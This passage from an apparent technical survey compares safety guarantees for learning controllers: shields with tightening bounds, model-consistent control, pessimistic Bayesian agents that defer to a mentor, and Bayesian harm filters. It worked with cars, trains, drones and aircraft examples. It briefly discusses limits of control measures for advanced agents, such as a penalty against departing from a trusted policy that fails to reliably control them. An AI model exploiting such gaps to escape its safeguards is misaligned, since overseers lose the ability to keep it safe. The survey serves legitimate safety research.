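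The proof adds one step to the argument for justified speculative control (JSC). Each update produces a false bound with probability at most the error probability assigned to it, and these assigned probabilities sum to at most ε. So with probability at least 1 − ε, all the bounds are true at all times, and the JSC argument applies unchanged.

This shield has no time limit, unlike one that looks 100 steps ahead. When the budget runs out, the agent stays as safe as before but stops learning new bounds. It can keep using the old bounds on familiar track, but on new track the slope bound loosens with distance until only F is left.

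If the agent trains over many episodes with a fresh budget for each, the risks add up. A budget of 10⁻⁷ per episode over 10,000 episodes allows a total risk of 0.1%.

The noise assumption is hard to check because a few thousand readings cannot confirm that a sensor is off by more than 5.6 standard deviations only once in 100 million times. Averaging also does not reduce a constant error. If a sensor with σ = 0.1 always reads 0.1 m/s² too low, perhaps because it is mounted at a slight tilt, then 100 readings in one place have a noise margin of only 0.056 m/s², and the resulting bound is almost certainly false. The train's controller also treats position and speed as exact. A controller with exact speeds could calculate the train's average acceleration over each cycle by subtracting speeds, and would have much less need for noisy measurements.

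### Four simulated tasks

Feng and colleagues tested the method with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. They compared an agent without a shield, one with a shield whose bounds stay fixed, and one with a shield whose bounds tighten. All three agents received the inferred bounds as an input, so the two shielded agents differed only in whether the shield used them. Fulton and Platzer's experiments lacked this comparison with a permanently cautious controller.

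Neither shielded agent crashed in any task, in training or testing. The other results are averages over three runs:

| Task | Reward, no shield | Reward, fixed bounds | Reward, tightening bounds | Crashes without shield, training | Crashes without shield, testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 110.7 | 1.3 |
| Train on varied tracks, precise sensor | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 102.7 | 0.0 |
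| Train on varied tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94.3 | 0.7 |
| Robot crossing a river | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 325.7 | 0.7 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987.0 | 25.0 |

In the hill example, a train starts 1,000 metres from a station at 30 m/s and must stop within the last 100 metres before it. Each second it brakes or accelerates at 4 m/s², and gravity adds an unknown amount. The track stays the same throughout training, which has a total budget of 10⁻³ for 80,000 steps. The sensor error is uniform between −0.3 and 0.3 m/s², so the normal-distribution formula doesn't apply, and the program needs a general inequality to bound the averaged noise.

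Whether measurements improve the shield's bounds depends on which inequality is used to compute the margin of error. Twenty steps' share of the failure-probability budget is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. At that probability, Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the fact that a reading's error can't exceed 0.3, gives a margin of 0.37 m/s² for an average of twenty readings. Chebyshev's inequality uses only the standard deviation and gives 77 m/s², which is useless because the engineer already knows that gravity adds at most 3 m/s². With Chebyshev's inequality, the agent earned 5.4, no better than with fixed bounds.

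(The paper gives the height of the hill's curve as 0.22 metres, which would change the train's acceleration by less than 0.002 m/s². A value of 0.22 *kilometres* fits the other numbers much better.)

In the varied-track experiments, the shape of the track changes from episode to episode, and the agent learns its inference policy along with its driving. The two versions of the task use the k and σ values from the outer columns of the margin table, and the results follow the same pattern. With the precise sensor and the quickly changing slope, a fixed rule that updated the bound at every step earned 9.6, and one that waited for 20 steps earned 8.5. With the noisy sensor and the smooth track, the same rules earned 6.4 and 8.7.

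The learned policy earned 9.1 in both versions. It beat both fixed rules in the noisy version but scored somewhat below the better one with the precise sensor, although Feng and colleagues describe it as matching the best rule in both. The rewards are also an imperfect measure of how fast the train arrives. The agent loses 0.05 for each step but gains 0.1 for each step on which it still has some budget, so a slow train that keeps some budget scores well.

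A robot has to cross a river at night by a bridge whose position it doesn't know. Its lamp reveals the bridge only from within 5 metres, and the readings get more precise as the robot approaches the river. The robot's motion is fully known, but the safety condition depends on the bridge's unknown position. The bridge extends 1 metre to either side of its centre. The shield keeps bounds on where the centre could be, and lets the robot cross only at a point that would be on the bridge for every centre within those bounds. The bounds must therefore be no more than 2 metres apart before the robot can cross.

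With fixed bounds, the robot never crosses the river. Its reward of −5.0 comes from 50 steps, the maximum episode length, at −0.1 each. With tightening bounds, it learned to walk to the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. It learned this search by ordinary trial and error, because looking for the bridge increased its reward, whereas μ-learning's active variant requires informative actions at a set rate.

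In the intruder example, two aircraft will meet in 40 seconds, and the agent controls the vertical acceleration of one of them. The other aircraft, the intruder, may be following the collision-avoidance rules, in which case it won't accelerate towards the agent's side. Otherwise, it may do anything within its physical limits. If the agent can establish that the intruder follows the rules, a gentler manoeuvre is enough. The paper gives the required vertical separation as 500 metres in one place and 200 metres in another.

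The agent has two tests of whether an intruder aircraft is compliant, a radio call and an analysis of its path. Each wrongly clears a non-compliant aircraft once in 10,000 times. The allowed error probability is 10⁻⁷ per episode, so one positive result is not enough, but two are, because the probability that both are wrong is only 10⁻⁸. Each test also fails to clear a compliant aircraft 10% of the time, so the agent can clear at most 81% of the compliant ones.

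On this evidence, μ-learning could never eliminate a non-compliant candidate, just as the unreliable phone operator never eliminated a model. The budget calculation assumes that the errors are accidental and independent, so it doesn't cover a hostile pilot, who could pass both tests by lying on the radio and flying compliantly for ten seconds.

Zero crashes in a few thousand episodes can't confirm a risk of 10⁻⁷, so runs with larger budgets are more informative. With a budget of 0.1 per episode, the train with the noisy sensor crashed 124 times in at least 4,000 training episodes. That is at most about 3%, well within the 10% that the theorem allows. At 10⁻³ it averaged 0.3 crashes, and at 10⁻⁵ it had none. In the aircraft task, raising the budget from 10⁻⁹ to 0.1 increased the reward from 6.0 to 10.1 without any crashes. The hill task had no crashes even with a budget of 1, for which the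 theorem gives no guarantee.

The shield took up less than 15% of training time in every task, or at most about 2.4 milliseconds per step, in unoptimised Python.

### What the expert has to supply

Like a finite set of candidates, the parametric model has to include the true model, but a continuous range is much easier to get right than a list of exact values. The bounds tighten around the true value from both sides, so the engineer doesn't have to choose between narrow and wide candidates. An unknown can also be a function of time, such as the intruder's altitude, as long as its rate of change has a known bound.

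However, the expert has to do more mathematics for each new machine. Besides the equations and the controller, the method needs limits such as F and k, a noise distribution, an invariant that works for all bounds at once, and rules for turning readings into bounds. A compiler then generates the claims to prove, none of which involves probability because the language handles the statistics. The case studies produced 32 claims, and KeYmaera X proved 27 of them automatically or with a trivial hint. Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user needs less than an hour for each of the rest, but they concede that writing such models takes considerable skill. By contrast, Fulton and Platzer's model updates can generate candidates and their proofs without a new idea for each one.

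If even one short stretch of the real track steepens faster than the limit k allows, every bound the train carries across it may be false. Feng and colleagues object to modeling the unknown function as a Gaussian process because the assumptions this requires are nearly impossible to validate by experiment. A limit like k is at least easy to interpret, and a surveyor could check it for a railway line, but for an unmapped road it would also be a guess.

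Other researchers have tried to automate more of this work. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) predicts the next state with a learned model and uses conformal prediction to set an error margin based on how wrong earlier predictions were. If the shield can't find an action that is predicted to be safe by that margin, it samples several and takes the one with the best predicted safety. By contrast, the train's shield always has a proved fallback as long as its bounds are true. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specification* (2025) deals with requirements that change while the system runs, rather than with unknown physics. Its shields took a few minutes to design in advance and between a fraction of a second and a few seconds to adapt at each step. Recomputing the shield from scratch was up to five times slower.

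### When bounds contradict each other

Unlike μ-learning, the parametric shield has no model monitor to detect when the physics no longer fits its models. It also doesn't check that its lower bounds stay below its upper bounds, and Feng and colleagues don't discuss what should happen if the bounds cross.

In a compatible environment, the probability of crossed bounds stays within the budget. But suppose the bounds on θ are 0.9 and 1.1, φ_hi is 0.2, and then wet leaves on the rails reduce θ to 0.5. Fresh readings show that θ is between 0.4 and 0.6. The program compares each new bound only with the old bound of the same kind, so it adopts 0.6 as the upper bound because 0.6 is tighter than 1.1, and rejects 0.4 as the lower bound because 0.4 is looser than 0.9. The controller then uses a lower bound of 0.9 and an upper bound of 0.6.

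The shield becomes *more* permissive because it still assumes strong brakes and now also assumes a weak engine. At 10 m/s, the minimum remaining distance at which it allows acceleration falls from 29.1 metres to 25.8, but a train with θ = 0.5 and φ = 0 needs 34.7. If that train accelerates with 26 metres left, it passes e at 6.6 m/s even if it brakes fully from the next cycle on.

The proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that all the bounds are true, and no value of θ satisfies both bounds. A single comparison in each cycle, θ_lo ≤ θ_hi, would detect this failure. This check wouldn't help with the train on the unknown slope, where the program keeps only an upper bound. If that bound is too low, later readings produce higher bounds, which the program discards as looser. To detect the error, the engineer would have to add a lower bound on f, which the controller doesn't otherwise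 need.

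## Trusting one consistent model, or weighting models by probability

μ-learning and the parametric shield both guard against everything that the evidence leaves open, however unlikely it is. Say that 60% of the cars in a fleet brake at 10 m/s², 30% at 5 and 10% at 2.5. At 10 m/s with 30 metres of clear road, nine cars in ten then hold back for nothing, because only the B = 2.5 candidate rules out accelerating.

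One way to get that room back is to act on a single model that fits the data and replace it when it fails. Another is to keep all the models and use their probabilities to decide which ones count. Anyone who uses either approach has to accept the risk to the tenth car. If that car accelerates when it is 30 metres from the obstacle, one second later it is 19 metres away and moving at 12 m/s. It needs 28.8 metres to stop from that speed, so it hits the obstacle at 7 m/s.

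### Acting on one model until the data contradict it

The first idea goes back to unfalsified control. In *The unfalsified control concept and learning* (1994, with a journal version in 1997), Safonov and Tsao look for controllers that the recorded data haven't yet shown to fail a performance requirement. Their method needs only the machine's inputs and outputs, not a model of it. Unlike μ-learning, which discards models, it discards controllers, and it switches to another whenever new data invalidate the current one.

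Ho, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty*, put models back in and prove how often such a method can go wrong. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

```
θ := a parameter value that fits every observation so far
take the action that the controller designed for θ chooses
observe the new state
```

Here θ is the set of unknown quantities, such as the braking rate, and its true value must lie in a known, bounded set. The controller must tolerate small errors in θ. As long as θ stays within a margin ρ of the true value, the machine may miss its requirement in at most M time steps. Ho and colleagues call each of these steps a mistake.

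With a finite list of candidates, the algorithm keeps a model until an observation contradicts it, then switches to another that fits all the observations so far. While it uses one model, everything it observes could have happened if that model were true, so it makes at most M mistakes. It never goes back to a contradicted model, so with n candidates it makes at most nM mistakes, and it may never select the true model.

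With a continuous range, θ could keep creeping through slightly different values forever. Ho and colleagues rule this out by requiring that θ move far only when the data have ruled out a lot. Over any period, its total movement may be at most γ times the distance between the set of consistent values at the start and the set at the end. If D is the diameter of the original set, then

`number of mistakes ≤ M · (2γD/ρ + 1)`

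This bound needs a selection rule with a known γ, and a controller that keeps meeting the requirement once it has met it, provided θ is within ρ of the truth. Such selection rules exist when the consistent values always form a convex set, meaning one without gaps or dents. For sets with gaps, Ho and colleagues prove a weaker bound, which can grow exponentially with the number of unknowns.

They tested the algorithm on a simulated cart that has to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. The track was short, the measurements were noisy, and nobody reset the cart during learning. Over 900 combinations of mass, length and friction, they compared it with a controller that knew the true values:

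| Time limit | Upright, true values known | Upright, values learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 s | 40% | 20% |
| 12 s | 99% | 80% |
| 30 s | 100% | 95% |
| 50 s | 100% | 100% |

The learning controller is slower, but it succeeds in every setting without a separate phase for measuring the cart. These figures measure speed and don't show how often the cart broke its limits on position or acceleration.

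### Why a limited number of mistakes isn't enough for collisions

Ho and colleagues work out their bound on the number of mistakes for a single number x that should stay between −1 and 1. It follows the equation `next x = αx + βu + w`, where u is the controller's input and w is a small disturbance. If α can be between −1 and 1 and β between 1 and 4, the bound is about 150 mistakes. Doubling D raises it to about 570.

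A robot arm succeeds if it strays from its path in 150 time steps and then follows it forever. The bound limits the total number of mistakes over an endless run, so it depends on the arm being able to recover from an error and on the same equations still describing it afterwards. A car's run ends at its first collision, so a guarantee of at most 150 collisions, or even at most one, is worthless.

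For such a controller, the count falls to zero if the car starts in a permitted state and the margin ρ covers the whole initial uncertainty. But then a single controller works for every candidate model. For the car, this is the cautious controller for B = 2.5.

Counting mistakes also doesn't measure how bad each one is. In *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, Ho (2026) constructs a controller whose number of mistakes grows only logarithmically with time but whose worst deviation is unbounded.

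### The worst deviation

Ho and colleagues therefore prove a second bound, on the size of the state. They assume that if θ is wrong by d, the next state is no larger than αd times the current one, plus a constant β. (These α and β are new constants.) With a selection rule that satisfies the movement limit, the state at time t is then at most

`e^(αγD) · (e^(−t)·|x₀| + β·e/(e − 1))`

where x₀ is the start state. If the nearest obstacle is further away than this, the bound rules out a collision. Unfortunately, it grows exponentially with the initial uncertainty.

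The true worst case can be far below the general bound. Ho's later paper solves the simplest example exactly. The state starts at 0 and follows `next x = ax + u + w`, where a is an unknown constant between −Δ and Δ, and the disturbance w is at most 1 in either direction. For Δ = 5, the general bound is about 35,000, but the best guarantee any controller can give is 1 + Δ, or 6. A controller that always acts on the midpoint of the consistent values of a achieves it.

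The state can reach 6 in two steps. It starts at 0, and the disturbance pushes it to 1. Because a was multiplied by zero, a cannot be inferred from this step, and the consistent values still run from −5 to 5. The controller therefore uses a = 0 and does nothing. In the worst case, a is 5 and the disturbance pushes the same way again, which takes the state to 6. Only a = 5 could have produced that jump, so from then on the controller cancels the growth exactly and the state stays between −1 and 1.

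This is also the best argument for trusting one model. At x = 1, keeping the next state within 2 requires u between −6 and −4 if a = 5, and between 4 and 6 if a = −5. No action is in both ranges, so μ-learning's rule would leave the agent with no permitted action. The midpoint controller still acts, and it recovers after one deviation of known size.

The method of selecting the model matters a great deal, since a controller that always uses the model at one end of the consistent range can reach 19 or more. Deliberate experiments raise the worst case here too, from 6 to 11 for a test input of size 1 at the start.

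For the car, by contrast, full braking is both the safe action and the informative one, and a controller that trusts one model loses this advantage. The most probable model, B = 10, lets the car accelerate at 30 metres. So does the midpoint of the range from 2.5 to 10, because braking at 6.25 m/s² takes only 22.5 metres.

### The pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that starts with a prior probability for each model and updates it by Bayes' rule. After each observation, the agent multiplies each model's probability by the probability that model gave to the observation, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a chosen level β. Then it follows the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest.

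Such an agent hardly explores, so it can hand a step over to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. To decide whether to do so, it draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. The mentor acts if this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

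Cohen and Hutter assume that the set of models is countable and contains the true one, which has a prior above zero. They assume the same about the mentor's policy, and they require every real reward to exceed some positive minimum. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and the chance of asking for help tends to zero.

Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a catastrophe that nobody thought to describe. It adds the assumption that the set contains every model up to some level of computational complexity, and that a program within matching limits could recognise E. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own action is then at least

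`1 − (1 − β)/(c·w)`

where w is the prior of the true model and c·w is the prior of one particular false model. That false model agrees with the true one until E happens and predicts zero reward forever after. No observation made before E can tell the two apart, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at c. If β is high enough, the false model always counts. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent prefers another action or hands over to the mentor.

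Pessimistic models that no observation can contradict are a nuisance in μ-learning, but here they provide the protection. The drawback is that β must be very close to 1. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.01, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999.

An agent that is pessimistic in this way doesn't just imitate its mentor. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who flips a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads earns twice as much. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β. They present the agent as an ideal that can be computed only for very simple sets of models.

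A more practical safeguard penalises an agent for departing from a model that predicts what a trusted policy would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty does not reliably control an advanced agent if the predictor is Bayesian. The paper proposes replacing the principle in its title with "Don't do anything I *mightn't* do".

### Bounding the chance of harm

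In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use probabilities to filter actions. Before each action, they want an upper limit on the chance of harm under the true theory, which nobody knows. They compare the problem to a committee in which one unknown member is right. Taking the average opinion fails if that member is in the minority. Taking the most worried member's opinion is always safe, but it lets one member with implausible fears block every action. They compromise by looking for a theory that is plausible and also predicts a high chance of harm.

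Their first theorem assumes a countable set of distinct theories, a true theory with a prior above zero, and observations drawn independently from one fixed distribution. For each action, the filter picks the theory with the largest product of probability and predicted harm. With probability 1, after some point this theory never underestimates the true chance of harm. The theorem doesn't establish when that point is reached. Also, a learning agent's observations are rarely independent, because its own actions influence them.

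The second theorem drops the assumption of independence. It uses the fact that, under Bayes' rule, the true theory's posterior has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior. The filter ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is kept at every step, and the largest harm predicted by any kept theory is never below the true harm.

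Weighting models by probability lets the agent use evidence that doesn't rule out any model, such as answers from the telephone operator on the mountain road, who is wrong in one call out of five. Suppose each model has a prior of 0.5, with δ = 0.05 and α = 0.02. Three independent calls that agree make one model 64 times as probable as the other. The less probable model's probability falls to 1.5%, which is below α, so the filter drops it and the car can leave the lay-by. The chance of dropping the true model at any point in the run is at most 5%.

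Bengio and colleagues tested the filters on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if it pays out too much. The average payout of each arm depends on ten hidden yes-or-no values, which gives 1,024 theories. Over 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps each, a filter with α near 0 rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, the filter rejected few actions and the agent died often. Intermediate values gave results close to those of a filter that averaged the predicted harm over all the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

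The theorem is of little use for this choice. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so δ = 0.05 requires an α below 0.00005, which leaves the agent able to do almost nothing. Risk also accumulates over an episode. Even with a filter that used the true theory, the agent died often when the filter allowed a 10% risk per step, which can accumulate to 93% over 25 steps.

### Which rules let the car accelerate

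An engineer has to define harm before applying these filters to the car. Accelerating at 30 metres doesn't cause a collision within the next second under any candidate model, so a filter that looks for collisions one step ahead would permit it. In the table, an action counts as harmful if it leaves the car without room to stop, which violates the invariant from the safety proof. The table's entries for the pessimistic agent are based on an assumed penalty that is far larger for a crash than for a late arrival.

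| Rule | Models that decide | Accelerate at 30 m? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| μ-learning | 10, 5, 2.5 | no |
| Most probable consistent model | 10 | yes |
| Midpoint of the consistent range | 6.25 | yes |
| Pessimistic agent, β below 0.6 | 10 | yes |
| Pessimistic agent, β from 0.6 to just under 0.9 | 10, 5 | yes |
| Pessimistic agent, β of 0.9 or more | 10, 5, 2.5 | no |
| Average harm, permitted risk of 10% or more | all, by probability | yes |
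| Average harm, permitted risk below 10% | all, by probability | no |
| Largest product of probability and harm | 2.5 | no |
| Ranked set, α above 0.1 | 10, or 10 and 5 | yes |
| Ranked set, α of 0.1 or less | 10, 5, 2.5 | no |

Every "yes" means the tenth car crashes at 7 m/s. The second theorem doesn't support any of these answers, because covering the case B = 2.5 with δ = 0.05 requires an α below 0.005. The version with a guarantee is therefore exactly as cautious as μ-learning at the start. With exact models and perfect sensors, one second of braking settles the question for every rule. Probabilities help only when the evidence is informative but noisy.

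The answers also depend on the priors, which μ-learning doesn't use. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent guards against B = 2.5. If the engineer had given B = 2.5 a prior of 4% and B = 5 the other 36%, the same agent would ignore B = 2.5 from the start. Fleet records could supply priors for brakes, but those priors would be wrong once it snowed. No such records exist for theories about the world in general, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes favouring simpler theories among those that fit the data.

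### Models that come back, and models that are all wrong

μ-learning never readmits a model it has ruled out, whereas a model that Bayes' rule has made improbable can become probable again. By then, however, the car may no longer have room to stop if that model is correct.

The pessimistic agent with β = 0.85 ignores B = 2.5 and accelerates 30 metres from the obstacle. It then brakes for a second and measures a drop in speed of 4.2 m/s. The measurement error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s. The probability of B = 2.5 rises from 10% to 17%, so the agent starts guarding against it. If the brakes are that weak, the car is by then 8.25 metres from the obstacle, travelling at 9.5 m/s, and needs 18 metres to stop.

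Bengio and colleagues' second theorem suggests a remedy, although they don't propose it. If α is small enough, the true theory stays in the ranked set throughout at least 95% of runs (for δ = 0.05). An engineer could therefore permanently delete any theory that leaves the set even once, and require each action to pass the controller monitors of all the remaining theories. Fulton and Platzer's induction would then hold with 95% confidence, provided the start state is valid and some action is safe under all the remaining theories.

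All of this assumes that the true theory is in the set. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum reply to Bengio and colleagues, singles out this assumption and the requirement that the set be countable. A continuous range of braking rates is uncountable. If the prior is spread smoothly over the range, each exact value has probability zero, and no positive α is small enough.

If the true model is missing from the candidates, the probability concentrates on the model closest to it. Suppose the real brakes deliver 4 m/s², and each measurement of the braking rate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 m/s². Of the three candidates, B = 5 is the closest. After about seven measurements, on average, the probability of B = 2.5 falls below 0.005, and the filter then relies on a braking rate higher than the real one. The calculation gives no sign of the error, because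 Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 after every observation, so some model always has the highest probability even when none of them fits. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) states its later guarantee relative to the Bayesian probabilities instead of the unknown truth, and excludes honest mistakes that come from a lack of data.

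## What happens when every candidate model is falsified

If no candidate model is accurate, observations can eventually contradict them all. Once all are ruled out, no monitor is left to reject an action, so μ-learning permits every action.

Fulton and Platzer's safety theorem assumes that one candidate is accurate, so falsifying every candidate doesn't contradict the theorem, but the theorem no longer applies. The run still meets their formal definition of a μ-learning process, because the conditions on actions hold trivially when the set of candidates is empty.

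The agent can't tell whether all its candidate models were wrong or sensor noise made it reject the correct one. If it rejected the correct one, the car was safe until the algorithm lifted the restrictions.

### Weak brakes, discovered too late

The car has candidate braking rates of 10, 5 and 2.5 m/s², but in this example its real brakes deliver only 1.5 m/s². It is travelling at 10 m/s, 30 metres from the obstacle, so it is only allowed to brake. One second later it is moving at 8.5 m/s with 20.75 metres left. None of the candidate models predicted this, so the algorithm drops all three.

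Stopping from 8.5 m/s takes 24.1 metres with these brakes, so the car will crash. The monitors detected the error at the first opportunity, but the car would have crashed whatever it did, because stopping from 10 m/s takes 33.3 metres and it had 30.

Even after every candidate model is falsified, the next action affects how fast the car hits the obstacle. The impact speed is 3.2 m/s if the car keeps braking and up to 12.5 m/s if it accelerates, which the empty set of remaining models allows.

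If the car had started with 34 metres, it could have stopped. After one second of braking it would have 24.75 metres left, enough to stop with 67 centimetres to spare. But the surviving set would be empty at that point too, and accelerating for one second would lead to a crash at 8 m/s.

Surprisingly, starting with 40 metres is worse. All three candidate models allow the car to accelerate and predict the same result, so the car learns nothing about its brakes. One second later, it is travelling at 12 m/s with 29 metres left and needs 48 metres to stop.

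Spare room at the start therefore protects the car only if the controller preserves it. To avoid a collision when the brakes deliver only 1.5 m/s², the car must always keep a gap of more than v²/3, whereas the B = 2.5 candidate requires v²/5. At 10 m/s, it would need 59 metres before accelerating instead of 39.8. A fourth candidate with B = 1.5 would impose exactly the same restrictions, so the engineer gains nothing by treating them as a safety margin instead.

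An early brake test at low speed requires less extra room: 3.3 metres at 5 m/s, compared with 120 metres at 30 m/s.

### Keeping a controller whose model has failed

In 2018, Fulton and Platzer suggested that an agent with no verified models left could look for an unverified one that might still give reasonable behaviour. They call this a last resort and give no rule for choosing the model. Justified speculative control can also reward the agent for returning to modelled states, but this comes without a guarantee too.

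The car's software can immediately obtain a verified, accurate replacement model by setting B to 1.5, because the original proof keeps B as a symbol. But that model's initial condition requires a gap of more than 24.1 metres, and the car has only 20.75. A new proof helps only if the current state satisfies the invariant of a model that is accurate from now on.

Sometimes a falsified model's controller would still keep the car safe, as the controller for B = 2.5 would if the real brakes delivered 4 m/s².

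An engineer can make use of this with a reserve model, "the brakes deliver at least 2.5 m/s²", which stays outside the candidate set:

```
if M is empty:
    if the reserve model fits the last transition
       and its invariant holds in the current state:
        allowed := the actions that pass the reserve's controller monitor
    else:
        allowed := { full braking }
```

A car that starts 30 metres from an obstacle at 10 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s² for one second is then 22 metres away, moving at 6 m/s. The reserve's invariant requires more than 7.2 metres at that speed, so the car is safe if the brakes always deliver at least 2.5 m/s². It may also accelerate, since that requires 19.8 metres.

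This broad model would restrict the car for as long as it survived if it were an ordinary candidate. Held in reserve, it has no effect until all the others have been falsified, but by then the car may already violate its invariant. Suppose the brakes first deliver 5 m/s², so that only B = 5 survives, and the car approaches to 8.5 metres at 9 m/s. If the brakes then fade to 4 m/s², the reserve model describes them correctly, but its invariant requires 16.2 metres. The car actually needs 10.1 metres to stop, so it crashes.

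In the B = 1.5 case, the reserve fails its own model monitor. Full braking is still the right action because it reduces the impact speed, but no proof supports it.

### Fallbacks and the length of a surprise

Mitsch and Platzer add a prediction monitor to their other checks. It is meant to switch to a fallback action before a deviation of up to a fixed size can break the invariant.

Suppose an engineer builds such a monitor for B = 2.5 and allows for a deviation of 1 m/s². The monitor then allows for braking as weak as 1.5 m/s² over the next second. At 10 m/s and 30 metres from the obstacle, it accepts braking because, even in the worst case, the car will have 20.75 metres left after that second and the B = 2.5 model requires only 14.45 metres to stop. If the brakes then recover to 2.5 m/s², the car stops 6.3 metres short of the obstacle.

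If the brakes stay weak, the prediction monitor accepts braking two more times. After three seconds, the car is 6.75 metres from the obstacle at 5.5 m/s, and the monitor rejects every action, including braking. The deviation never exceeds the permitted 1 m/s², but it lasts longer than one cycle.

The length of a surprise affects the required room much more than one might expect:

| Speed (m/s) | Room to stop if B = 2.5 throughout (m) | If B = 1.5 for the first second, then 2.5 (m) | If B = 1.5 throughout (m) |
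| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 20 | 23.7 | 33.3 |
| 20 | 80 | 87.7 | 133.3 |
| 30 | 180 | 191.7 | 300 |

At 30 m/s, protecting against a one-second deviation requires about 12 metres of clearance, while protecting against permanently weak brakes requires 120. Any claim that a fallback is safe under bounded deviation must therefore include the deviation's maximum size and duration. The fallback must also work under that deviation, so full braking is a poor choice when the brakes are faulty.

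### Shrinking the trusted region

A machine can also become more cautious before its model fails outright. *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, by Akametalu, Fisac and colleagues, presents such a method for machines whose physics is partly known. The method combines a set of known equations with an unknown disturbance that depends on the machine's state, such as the turbulence a drone meets near the ground.

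Their program estimates the disturbance with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function. It uses measurements in some states to compute a best estimate for any other state, along with a standard deviation that grows with distance from the measurements. The method assumes that the disturbance lies within two or three standard deviations of the estimate.

A second program treats the control problem as a game in which the disturbance takes the most harmful value within that interval. For each state x, it computes a safety value V(x), which is the closest the machine would come to any of its limits if its controller responded to the disturbance as well as possible. Where V(x) is positive, the machine can stay within its limits forever, so the learning agent may take any action. A safe controller takes over at the boundary, where V(x) is zero.

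During operation, the software compares each measured disturbance with its interval and computes a score that is 1 in the middle of the interval, 0 at its edge and negative outside. If the score falls to a threshold (0.1 in the drone experiments), the software raises the boundary from V = 0 to the machine's current safety value. The agent can then act freely only in states safer than the one where the mismatch occurred.

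Switching to the safe controller after a mismatch can preserve a safety proof because a machine has to cross a region's boundary to leave it. If the disturbance lies within its predicted interval at every state with V = 2, the safe controller can prevent the machine from crossing to lower values of V, however wrong the model is elsewhere. Without the check for mismatches, safety depends on the predictions along one boundary, V = 0. After a mismatch at V = 3, it is enough for the predictions to be right along any one boundary from V = 0 to V = 3. The software can't confirm that such a boundary exists, since it hasn't measured the disturbance there.

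Akametalu and colleagues state this result for measurements still inside the interval. Their proof seems to require only that the boundary be intact, so a single reading outside the interval wouldn't by itself invalidate the guarantee.

In tests of the method, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) had to follow a deliberately dangerous altitude path for 60 seconds. In one comparison, the software was given a disturbance bound ten times smaller than before. Without the online check, the drone hit the ground twice. With the check, the software kept shrinking the safe region until the drone had retreated to the state it calculated to be safest. The software then computed a new model whose safe region was about as large as the one from the original, larger bound.

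The second drone avoided a crash, but no proof guaranteed that it would, because the measured disturbance was outside its interval from the start. Akametalu and colleagues describe the retreat as the system's best effort. They report one flight with the check and one without, which shows that the retreat can work but not how often.

The method is best suited to local errors, because if the brakes are weak everywhere, no boundary stays intact. If the car uses its spare room under B = 2.5 as its safety value, that value falls from 10 metres to 6.3 in the first second and keeps falling even under full braking.

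*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) replaced the fixed threshold with probabilities. Its stronger version estimates the probability that at least one boundary at or below the current safety value is intact. If that probability falls to, say, 95%, the safe controller takes over. The machine then stays safe forever with at least that probability, provided the Gaussian process describes the disturbance correctly.

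The calculation is hard to carry out because current numerical methods can handle only about 25 points at once, far too few to cover many boundaries. A faster version checks only the machine's current state. It guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the safe controller won't reduce the safety value at that moment, which is much weaker than guaranteeing that the machine will stay safe forever.

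A quadrotor using this framework learned in flight to follow a vertical path without crashing. Fisac and colleagues then switched on a fan that the drone had never encountered. The drone backed away from the disturbed air when the online check was running. Without the check, the same kind of disturbance could drive it into the ground, even under a safe controller designed for a range of disturbances.

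The online check is necessary because recomputing the safe region takes seconds or minutes. The check uses values the program has already computed, so it reacts in time.

### Repairing the assumptions

All the responses so far try to preserve the original safety condition. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) allows the condition to change. Its shield comes from a specification made up of assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the agent must meet if those assumptions hold. The specification is written in GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic, which expresses claims about what is always or eventually true. A program can compute a shield efficiently from a GR(1) specification.

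One example is a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when methane is present, because the pump could ignite the gas. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two guarantees conflict, and the shield has no correct action.

When the software detects such a violation, it pauses the agent and repairs the specification:

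```
weaken the assumptions until they fit what has happened
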